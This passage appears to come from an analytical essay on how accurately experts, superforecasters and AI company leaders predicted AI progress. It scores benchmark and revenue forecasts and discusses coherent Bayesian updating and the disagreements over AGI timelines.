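Some of them come from the 2022 tournament whose numbers Hadshar put into Cotra's model. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on four AI results that did happen:

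| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

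$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If we treat the four results as yes-or-no questions, the experts score 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, so both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time. This comparison is a little harsh because the results have a common cause, and anyone who misjudged in 2022 how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four.

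Forecasters had also underestimated progress on benchmarks before 2022, even with money at stake, according to an analysis of an earlier AI tournament on Metaculus, published by Open Philanthropy.

LEAP's panelists have since repeated it. Todd is one of them, and his October 2026 comparison includes his own forecasts, so he is partly judging his own accuracy, though he does report his misses.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Panel | Todd | What happened |
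|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% (experts) | 23% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| Task time horizon at 80% success | 3 to 3.5 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | \$90 billion (superforecasters) | \$225 billion (all leading companies) | \$100 billion by July 2026 |

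The FrontierMath scores may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. But the best score had already passed Todd's forecast six months earlier.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years sooner than expected. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the percentages make it look. Todd's higher figure of 53% may refer to a different set of problems, since the site keeps changing them.

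The time horizon forecasts allow a guess at what the panelists were doing. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, 8.4 months later. That is one doubling every

$$\frac{8.4}{\log_2(3.4/1.5)} \approx 7.1 \text{ months}$$

which is almost exactly the rate METR had measured from 2019 to early 2025. At the four-month rate of more recent models, the horizon would reach 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast. By May 8 it had passed the public's median of 3 hours and nearly reached those of the experts and superforecasters, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. The panel does seem to have extrapolated, then, but from a trend that was out of date.

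A different group did much better on 2025. The 421 volunteers in the survey that was open when OpenAI announced o3 came mostly from the readership of AI Digest, which ran it. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Epoch AI scored their forecasts for the end of the year:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
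| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer jobs) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |

The forecasts were close on two tests, too high on one and too low on the other two. The FrontierMath median makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because forecasts made before o3 erred in the opposite direction from those made after it.

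Forecasts for Cybench were too low partly because the questionnaire understated the best existing score. It gave 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents expected the odds of success to triple. Tripling the odds from 45% would have given a forecast of about 71%, removing nearly half of the error.

### A famous problem solved 28 years early

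In December 2024, ESPAI's respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Less than two years later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians had verified it with several checkers by the next day.

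A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of a much earlier date. Someone who gives the event the same chance every year, and even odds within 30 years, gives the first two years a probability of

$$1 - 0.5^{2/30} \approx 4.5\%$$

LEAP's experts had less reason to be surprised. Their question also counted cases where AI substantially assisted, and the median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. A quarter of them put it at 50% or higher by 2030. One event given a 10% chance isn't enough to show that the panel forecast badly, but it is evidence in the same direction as the test scores.

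Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He explains that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. He was relying on a modest theory of what research requires, and it made his forecast worse than one based on the trend in test scores might have been. By October, he notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

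### Forecasts that were too fast

Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, marks him correct. The technologist Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, a forecast the collection marks as false.

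McLau's case shows a weakness of grading forecasts by deadline. He was wrong by less than a year, yet his forecast scored 0.36 on the Brier scale, while someone who gave 2% for 2025 because they expected to wait until 2054 gets an almost perfect 0.0004.

The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated how fast each quantity had changed relative to the scenario. A pace of 50% means that a change that took six months in the scenario took twelve in reality. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026, and by July new data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

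Individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. The scenario also predicted that a leading AI company would be worth \$500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction, at about \$20 billion a year compared with the predicted \$18 billion.

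The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction counts. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The scenario does far worse on work inside companies, where Naam calculates that the horizons it implies are 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's tasks. The overall figure also depends on the method. For the February data, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking the median of those predictions gives 84%.

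The authors graded themselves, so some caution is in order, though they chose one of the less flattering averages. Still, 65% or 75% is a good result for a story that they considered faster than the likely course of events. Todd counts the story among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

Company leaders' failed forecasts were too early. AI Forecast Ledger lists as wrong Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human failed about a year after he made it, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The only correct forecast on the ledger's list was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

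Anthropic's most ambitious forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this as the only official AGI date from an AI company and explains why its author was skeptical. The Riemann proof suggests that Anthropic was not far off in mathematics, but the forecast covered most disciplines.

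### Which group did best

Of the groups Todd compared, company leaders made the most accurate forecasts, followed by AI experts. But the leaders' ranking is the least certain, because nobody asked them a fixed list of questions.

The 2022 tournament allows a fairer comparison between experts and superforecasters, and the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. This seems to be because superforecasters generally expected less change. That made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, where progress was slow. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected \$3.50. The actual price was \$7.50.

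Superforecasters may show such caution because of how they earned the title. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that many of those on the LEAP panel were in the most accurate 2% of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. On geopolitical questions, a forecaster can do well by predicting that this year will resemble the last. Superforecasters may be losing that habit when they forecast AI, since in spring 2026 those on the panel expected slightly longer time horizons than the experts did.

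Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in the 2022 tournament. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly.

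### Why the errors keep falling on the same side

A forecaster who corrects his estimate every year can still underestimate progress every year. Suppose AI's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, or three times a year. Piet first assumes the old rate of one doubling every seven months, or about 1.7 a year. After each year, he moves his estimate halfway to the rate he has just observed.

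| Year | Doublings Piet expects | His forecast | Actual horizon | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 41 hours | 64 hours | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 410 hours | 512 hours | 1.2 |

Piet is too low every time. His relative error shrinks, but in hours he misses by 5, then 23, then 102, so he may feel that he is getting worse. If $e_0$ is his first error in doublings per year and $\lambda$ is the share of the gap he closes each time, his error after $k$ revisions is

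$$e_k = (1-\lambda)^k e_0$$

This error never changes sign. If the growth rate itself rises by $a$ doublings a year every year, the error settles at $a/\lambda$ instead of shrinking to zero. If $a$ and $\lambda$ are both a half, the error settles at one doubling, so the actual value is then twice Piet's forecast every year for as long as the acceleration lasts.

Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress continued at the faster rate. He also found it hard to think in multiples. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%, but he had tended to expect another two points.

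Cotra made a similar error in January 2026, despite having come third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey. The longest 50% time horizon was then about five hours. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings she had expected in the whole year. She already considered her forecast much too conservative, although it had not failed and METR's estimate was very uncertain.

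In April 2026, LEAP's panelists still forecast time horizons growing at the old rate, although a year of faster results was available to them. This is better evidence that forecasters revise too slowly than a run of misses in one direction, which could come from a single surprise that made every earlier forecast wrong at once. The forecasts made after o3 were slightly too high, which shows that people can also revise too far.

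### Revenue, jobs and growth

Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue even more than test scores. The volunteers' median forecast for the end of 2025 was about half the true figure. The questionnaire gave them an outdated starting number, but that explains little of the error. Tripling, the top of the past trend, would have taken revenue from the correct starting figure of \$6.4 billion to only \$19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning \$38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around \$65 billion a year by then.

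Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, a small share but more than the 4% that most panelists expected. The volunteers in the 2025 survey expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

AI revenue can grow quickly without much visible effect on the economy, since even \$100 billion a year is only about a third of one percent of American GDP. Epoch AI quotes Patel's summary that models become impressive as fast as people with early AGI dates predict, but become useful only as fast as people with late dates predict. Revenue is an exception, since it has grown faster than either group expected.

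### What this reveals about AGI dates

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those with later dates, but the later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate. The difference was not statistically significant, so these short-term results give no reason to trust the early AGI dates more.

A result can only favor one view over another if the two views gave it different probabilities:

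$$\frac{P(\text{early} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{late} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{early})}{P(\text{late})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{early})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{late})}$$

Suppose Ruth thinks AGI will arrive in 2032 and Ines in 2060, and you consider them equally likely to be right. Ruth gave a 30% chance to the test score that AI later achieved, and Ines gave it 25%, so your confidence in Ruth should rise from 50% to about 55%. Ines, like Erdil, doubts that high scores mean AGI is much closer, and test scores can't show whether she is right about that.

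The survey also covered a narrow range of dates. Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so those with "later" dates mostly expected it in the 2030s, and we can't infer how accurate someone who expected it in 2080 would have been. LEAP's experts gave much later AGI dates than the volunteers and their benchmark forecasts were too low, which suggests that earlier dates may be associated with accuracy over a wider range. But the two groups answered different questions about different years. In the 2022 tournament, which covered a broad range of opinion, there was almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI.

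Its participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, close to the worst possible score of 1. If he doesn't, their scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, and someone who expects AGI in 2035 would score about as well as someone who expects it in 2080.

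## Whether following recent progress is a mistake

A forecaster who expects AGI sooner after every impressive release may be reacting to how impressive each one felt. People give vivid events too much weight, move towards dates that respected colleagues name, and start from whatever number they saw last. If habits like these explain most revisions, the resulting dates are weak evidence about an event that could be decades away. The online essay *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* goes further and calls all AGI forecasts "completely unrigorous and worthy of extreme skepticism".

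But the essay's own reasons for doubt also come from recent news. They include worries about a financial bubble and a study in which AI coding assistants made programmers 19% less productive. METR's later experiment found a gain. Someone who moves their AGI forecast later after a disappointing study is following recent progress just as much as someone who moves it earlier after a good model.

The main argument for following recent progress is that forecasters have nothing better to go on. Nobody has a tested theory of what AGI requires, and the theory-based models gave chances between 8% and 47% for 2050. A forecaster who ignores new measurements must therefore keep an older number that had no better support. But this doesn't show that any particular measurement is relevant to AGI, or how far a good result should move the date.

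### What a coherent forecaster has to do

Probability theory limits how far a forecaster can expect to move. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained the limit in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. He was writing about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but the same arithmetic applies to the chance that AGI arrives by a given year. The probability someone gives today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give later:

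$$P_{\text{now}} = \sum_i P(\text{result}_i) \times P_{\text{later}}(\text{result}_i)$$

Suppose Ines gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2037. She thinks next year's results are as likely to be impressive as not, and she knows that impressive results would raise her estimate to 30%. Unimpressive results must then lower it to 10%, because $0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 20\%$. If unimpressive results would leave it at 20%, the average of her two possible estimates is 25%, and she should already be saying 25%.

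Otherwise, she could lose money by her own estimate. If she now sees a 20% chance of AGI by 2037, she would sell a ticket that pays \$100 if AGI arrives by then for \$22, even though she expects the ticket to be worth \$25 to her, on average, a year later.

The more she expects to be impressed, the further a dull year has to move her:

| Chance of impressive results | If they come | If they don't |
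|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 19% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% | 5% |
| 67% | 30% | 0% |

If the chance of the rise is above two in three, no fall is large enough to balance it, so 20% is too low. Carlsmith points out that, in general, nobody should think there is more than a one-in-$x$ chance that their probability will rise $x$-fold. The superforecasters who gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists should have seen at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 10%.

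None of this applies directly to median dates, which can move later each year just because AGI hasn't arrived. To check someone's revisions, we need their probabilities for a fixed year, which published timelines often leave out.

The direction of the next change can also be predictable. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Their confidence will probably rise, but the average expected change is still zero, because a 99% chance of gaining one percentage point balances a 1% chance of losing 99. Similarly, Ines thinks that 2037 will probably come without AGI, so she should expect her probability to end up at zero. If she expects the next few models to make her less sceptical, she should ask whether she really believes 20%.

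### Being moved by something you expected

Carlsmith thinks he made this kind of mistake himself. In an earlier report on AI risk, he gave a 65% chance that advanced AI systems able to plan and act would exist by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe by then. These figures imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems are built. On reflection, he expected he would be much more worried than that if he saw a machine outperform people at science and strategy.

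Carlsmith also noticed that results he had expected could still change his views. In 2023, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where the characters organized a Valentine's Day party. The paper describing this made him feel it was more likely that we live in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have put a very high probability on someone building such a thing, so seeing it should hardly have changed his mind.

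The critics would call this salience, and they would be right that the paper should not have changed Carlsmith's view so much when he read it. But his usual remedy is to change his view earlier, before the vivid event. He thinks abstract beliefs about the future often fail to sink in until people see an example, and he generally trusts his later, better-informed self, except where he knows of a bias. For example, people who are afraid of flying know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they should not raise their estimate at home because of that.

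So the averaging rule can show that two of Ines's numbers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Perhaps 20% is too low, or 30% would be an overreaction. The scored forecasts include both kinds of error.

How much forecasters revise their views should depend on how much more likely the result was under one view than under another. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about sending weapons to Ukraine. In the first, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and in the second it has no chance. Someone who starts with even odds and sees no strike after three deliveries should still give the first theory a 48.5% chance of being true.

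A dramatic event that both sides considered about equally likely should not change a forecast much either. Suppose a strong new model had a 60% chance of appearing if AGI is coming by 2037, and a 50% chance if it isn't. Ines's forecast should then rise from 20% to 23%. To justify 30%, the model would have to be about 1.7 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2037 as if it isn't.

### Late revisions and runs of revisions

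Mowshowitz's complaint about the November 2026 revisions is, in effect, that people broke the averaging rule. He wrote that many of the changes "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously", and asked what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He is right about anyone who had expected METR to confirm what the companies were saying. Suppose someone's forecast was 20%, and they thought there was a 70% chance that METR would confirm the companies' claims, which would raise their forecast to 40%. Even if the alternative would have lowered it to zero, the average would be 28%, so they should have raised their forecast before the report came out.

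If forecasters had thought confirmation only 30% likely, they could consistently have stayed at 20% and then jumped to 40% when it came. But they would also have had to drop to about 11% if the report had found no acceleration. People who revised in November can ask themselves whether they would really have lowered their estimates that way.

Mowshowitz also worries that some people have gone too far and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. He thinks past failures matter less than what happens next, much as Carlsmith advises people whose old estimate was wrong to say "oops" instead of defending it. Someone who updated in November, later than they should have, may still have reached the right estimate.

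A long run of revisions in one direction is often a sign that a forecaster is always behind. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in a row towards earlier dates would happen only about 3% of the time. But a forecaster can reasonably expect a revision in one direction to be more likely than in the other. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with an example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so they begin with an 8% chance of dying. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers should expect to pass that point without seeing a sign and raise their estimate to 10%, even though they will probably survive.

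Forecasts of AGI can work the same way. Suppose Ines reaches her 20% by giving an 80% chance that AI will take over programming in the next five years and a 25% chance that, if it does, the rest of AGI will follow by 2037. If the evidence on programming comes in gradually, her forecast could rise by one point a year from 20% to 25%. She should think it 80% likely that all five revisions will be upward.

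However, she can't predictably get past 25% this way. How far a forecaster has moved is therefore more informative than how often. If Ines reached 60% after five years, her probability would have tripled from 20%, and at the start she should have given that at most a one-in-three chance.

Real revisions are harder to judge because we rarely know what probability the forecaster originally gave to the new date. Lifland's median, for example, moved from 2060 to 2031. If in 2021 he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, which is only a guess, he should have thought there was at most a 20% chance that this estimate would later rise to 50%. Such a rise would be a surprise, but professional forecasters should have a few surprises of that size.

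If AGI really is close, a forecaster who started with a late date could revise promptly and still move it earlier many times in a row, because most new evidence would point to an earlier arrival.

The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved in both directions, which is some evidence against constant lateness. News coverage can hide this. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published in October, presents Kokotajlo's January revision as his latest, although he had moved his forecast for an Automated Coder to an earlier date in April and again in August.

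### Same trends, different dates

Two forecasters can follow the same results closely and still disagree by more than a decade. In November 2026 Patel brought together Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought.

Erdil said his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion in which the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. AI research might then make something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence justifies only a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

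Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over the whole research process in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then probably speed up a lot, and he expects present weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly as it does.

A small model shows why existing trends can't decide between them. Suppose every doubling in the efficiency of AI software allows AI researchers to find another $r$ doublings on the same hardware. The total number of doublings that follow from the first one, including the first, is

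$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is below 1. If $r$ is 0.7, software improves about tenfold and then stalls. At the recent rate of a tripling every year, that is about two years' worth of progress. If $r$ is 0.94, the loop delivers more than ten years' worth. If $r$ is 1 or more, it runs until something else stops it. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic can't tell us whether $r$ is 0.7 or 0.94. It measures how fast progress is now, and $r$ depends on how soon good ideas become harder to find.

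This is a question about how research works, and a forecaster has to answer it from theory, from the history of other technologies, or by guessing. The two forecasters' median dates make their disagreement look larger than it is, however. Erdil's figures of 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 and 50% for full automation by 2040 imply a 37.5% chance of automation by 2040 if there is no explosion. Suppose that chance builds up evenly from 2029 and that an explosion brings full automation with it. We can then change only the chance of an explosion:

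| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Median for full automation |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2040 |
| 30% | 2037 |
| 40% | Late 2033 |
| 45% | 2031 |
| 55% | Before 2029 |

Changing one probability in Erdil's forecast from 20% to 55% would alone move the median by more than eleven years. Patel writes that both men agree the difference in their probabilities is not huge. The table treats superintelligence and full automation as one milestone, but robots could take longer, which would account for part of the gap too.

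Erdil's forecast has changed a lot. In 2025 he told Patel that AGI would take another three decades. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, he and his colleague Matthew Barnett discussed why progress had been so uneven. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. The person who posted the summary had not listened to the podcast and couldn't vouch for the summary. The main issue was whether acting independently over a long period is a much harder problem than specialized skill.

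If working independently is much harder than answering exam questions, better exam scores are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Growth in task time horizons is a better guide because long tasks require some independence. Erdil could therefore have shortened his forecast from about 30 years to 14 without changing his view of what was difficult.

### Doubts about scaling

Many AI researchers think that current methods lack something AGI will need. For a report published in March 2025, the professional association AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them mainly in academia and a fifth students. Of those asked, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the report, said that the vast investment in scaling seemed misplaced without a comparable effort to understand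 the systems, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*.

The 76% figure may come from fewer people than the headlines suggest. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose AI with a physical body. If a similar share chose AGI, the 76% is out of about 150 to 260 people, who probably had stronger opinions about AGI than the other respondents.

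The question asked about all current approaches, though Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites the result as evidence that many researchers doubt systems based on predicting the next word. It is also unclear what respondents counted as "scaling up". OpenAI had announced o3 only a few months before the report came out, so some may have considered training models to reason part of the current approach, and others may have considered it something new.

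The question also didn't specify a date, so the early forecasts could be correct even if the 76% are right about scaling. Someone could doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect researchers to find the missing method by 2032. Kokotajlo makes a similar argument, as he expects automated researchers to remove the limitations of today's models. Patel also doubts current models but forecasts an early date.

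Another AAAI question comes closer to testing a theory. Of those who answered, 62% thought symbolic techniques, which apply explicit logical rules, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against that view, because neural networks found the arguments. A symbolic program, Lean, checked many of the proofs, but that is a much smaller contribution than most of these respondents seem to have had in mind.

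Later sceptics have given more specific reasons. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, thinks that language models mostly recombine what they have seen and struggle with truly unfamiliar problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup for OpenAI's models but 62.7% with the standard one, a gap that Voss cites. The gap is a good reason to distrust the higher score, but a model that could do little with unfamiliar problems would be unlikely to score 62.7%, unless the test is less demanding than intended.

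Marcus makes a different objection, that GPT-6 Astra's record score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index only continued the existing curve. But a trend forecast doesn't require a break from the curve. If the index measures the right thing, scores that stay on the curve will eventually reach any threshold, so Marcus would have to show that the index measures the wrong thing.

Critics of forecasting rarely give dates, but in December 2025 the hardware researcher Tim Dettmers predicted that AI progress would stall by 2027, because each generation of chips was gaining less speed for the added power and chip area. One upgrade made chips three times as fast for 1.7 times the power, which raised speed per watt about 1.8 times. The next made them 2.5 times as fast for another 1.7 times the power, which raised speed per watt only about 1.5 times, and it also doubled the chip's area. But software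 has been tripling in efficiency every year, so progress could continue for some time even if chips stopped improving. There has been no sign of a stall so far.

### What each side would have to show

Critics who say that forecast dates swing too much could test this by checking whether revisions tend to reverse. If forecasters overreact to an AI release, their probabilities should drift back over the following months. If they update too slowly, as Mowshowitz suspects, each revision should make another in the same direction more likely. A coherent forecaster's revisions would show neither pattern on average.

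There is also a limit on the total amount of movement. If a forecaster begins at probability $p_0$ and the question is eventually settled, the squares of all the changes should on average add up to

$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0)$$

For Ines at 20%, the limit is 0.16. Each ten-point swing uses up 0.01 of it, so the limit allows her at most 16 such swings, on average, between now and 2037. If she changes her forecast by ten points every time a company releases an important model, she could exceed that within two years. A single forecaster may make unusually many large changes by chance, so the test requires many people or many questions.

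LEAP could begin to run both tests by asking its question about AI's importance by 2040 a third time. The results would show whether panelists who raised their answers between the first two rounds raised them again, or lowered them by more than careless answering would explain.

Those who defend basing forecasts on recent progress have to show that their measurements predict something closer to AGI than the next test score. Forecasts by Erdil and Kokotajlo will help test this. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. He expects both without an intelligence explosion, so seeing them would not favor Kokotajlo's view over his, but seeing an AI company fully automate its research process would.

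If 2027 ends without such automation, Kokotajlo should become less confident, but perhaps by less than critics hope. Suppose someone gives it a 55% chance of happening in 2027, 25% in 2028 or 2029, and 20% later or never. If 2027 passes without it and they learn nothing else, they should give it a 56% chance of happening in the next two years. A missed date would be stronger evidence against the theory if its supporters also forecast milestones along the way, such as how much faster research should be by the middle of 2027.
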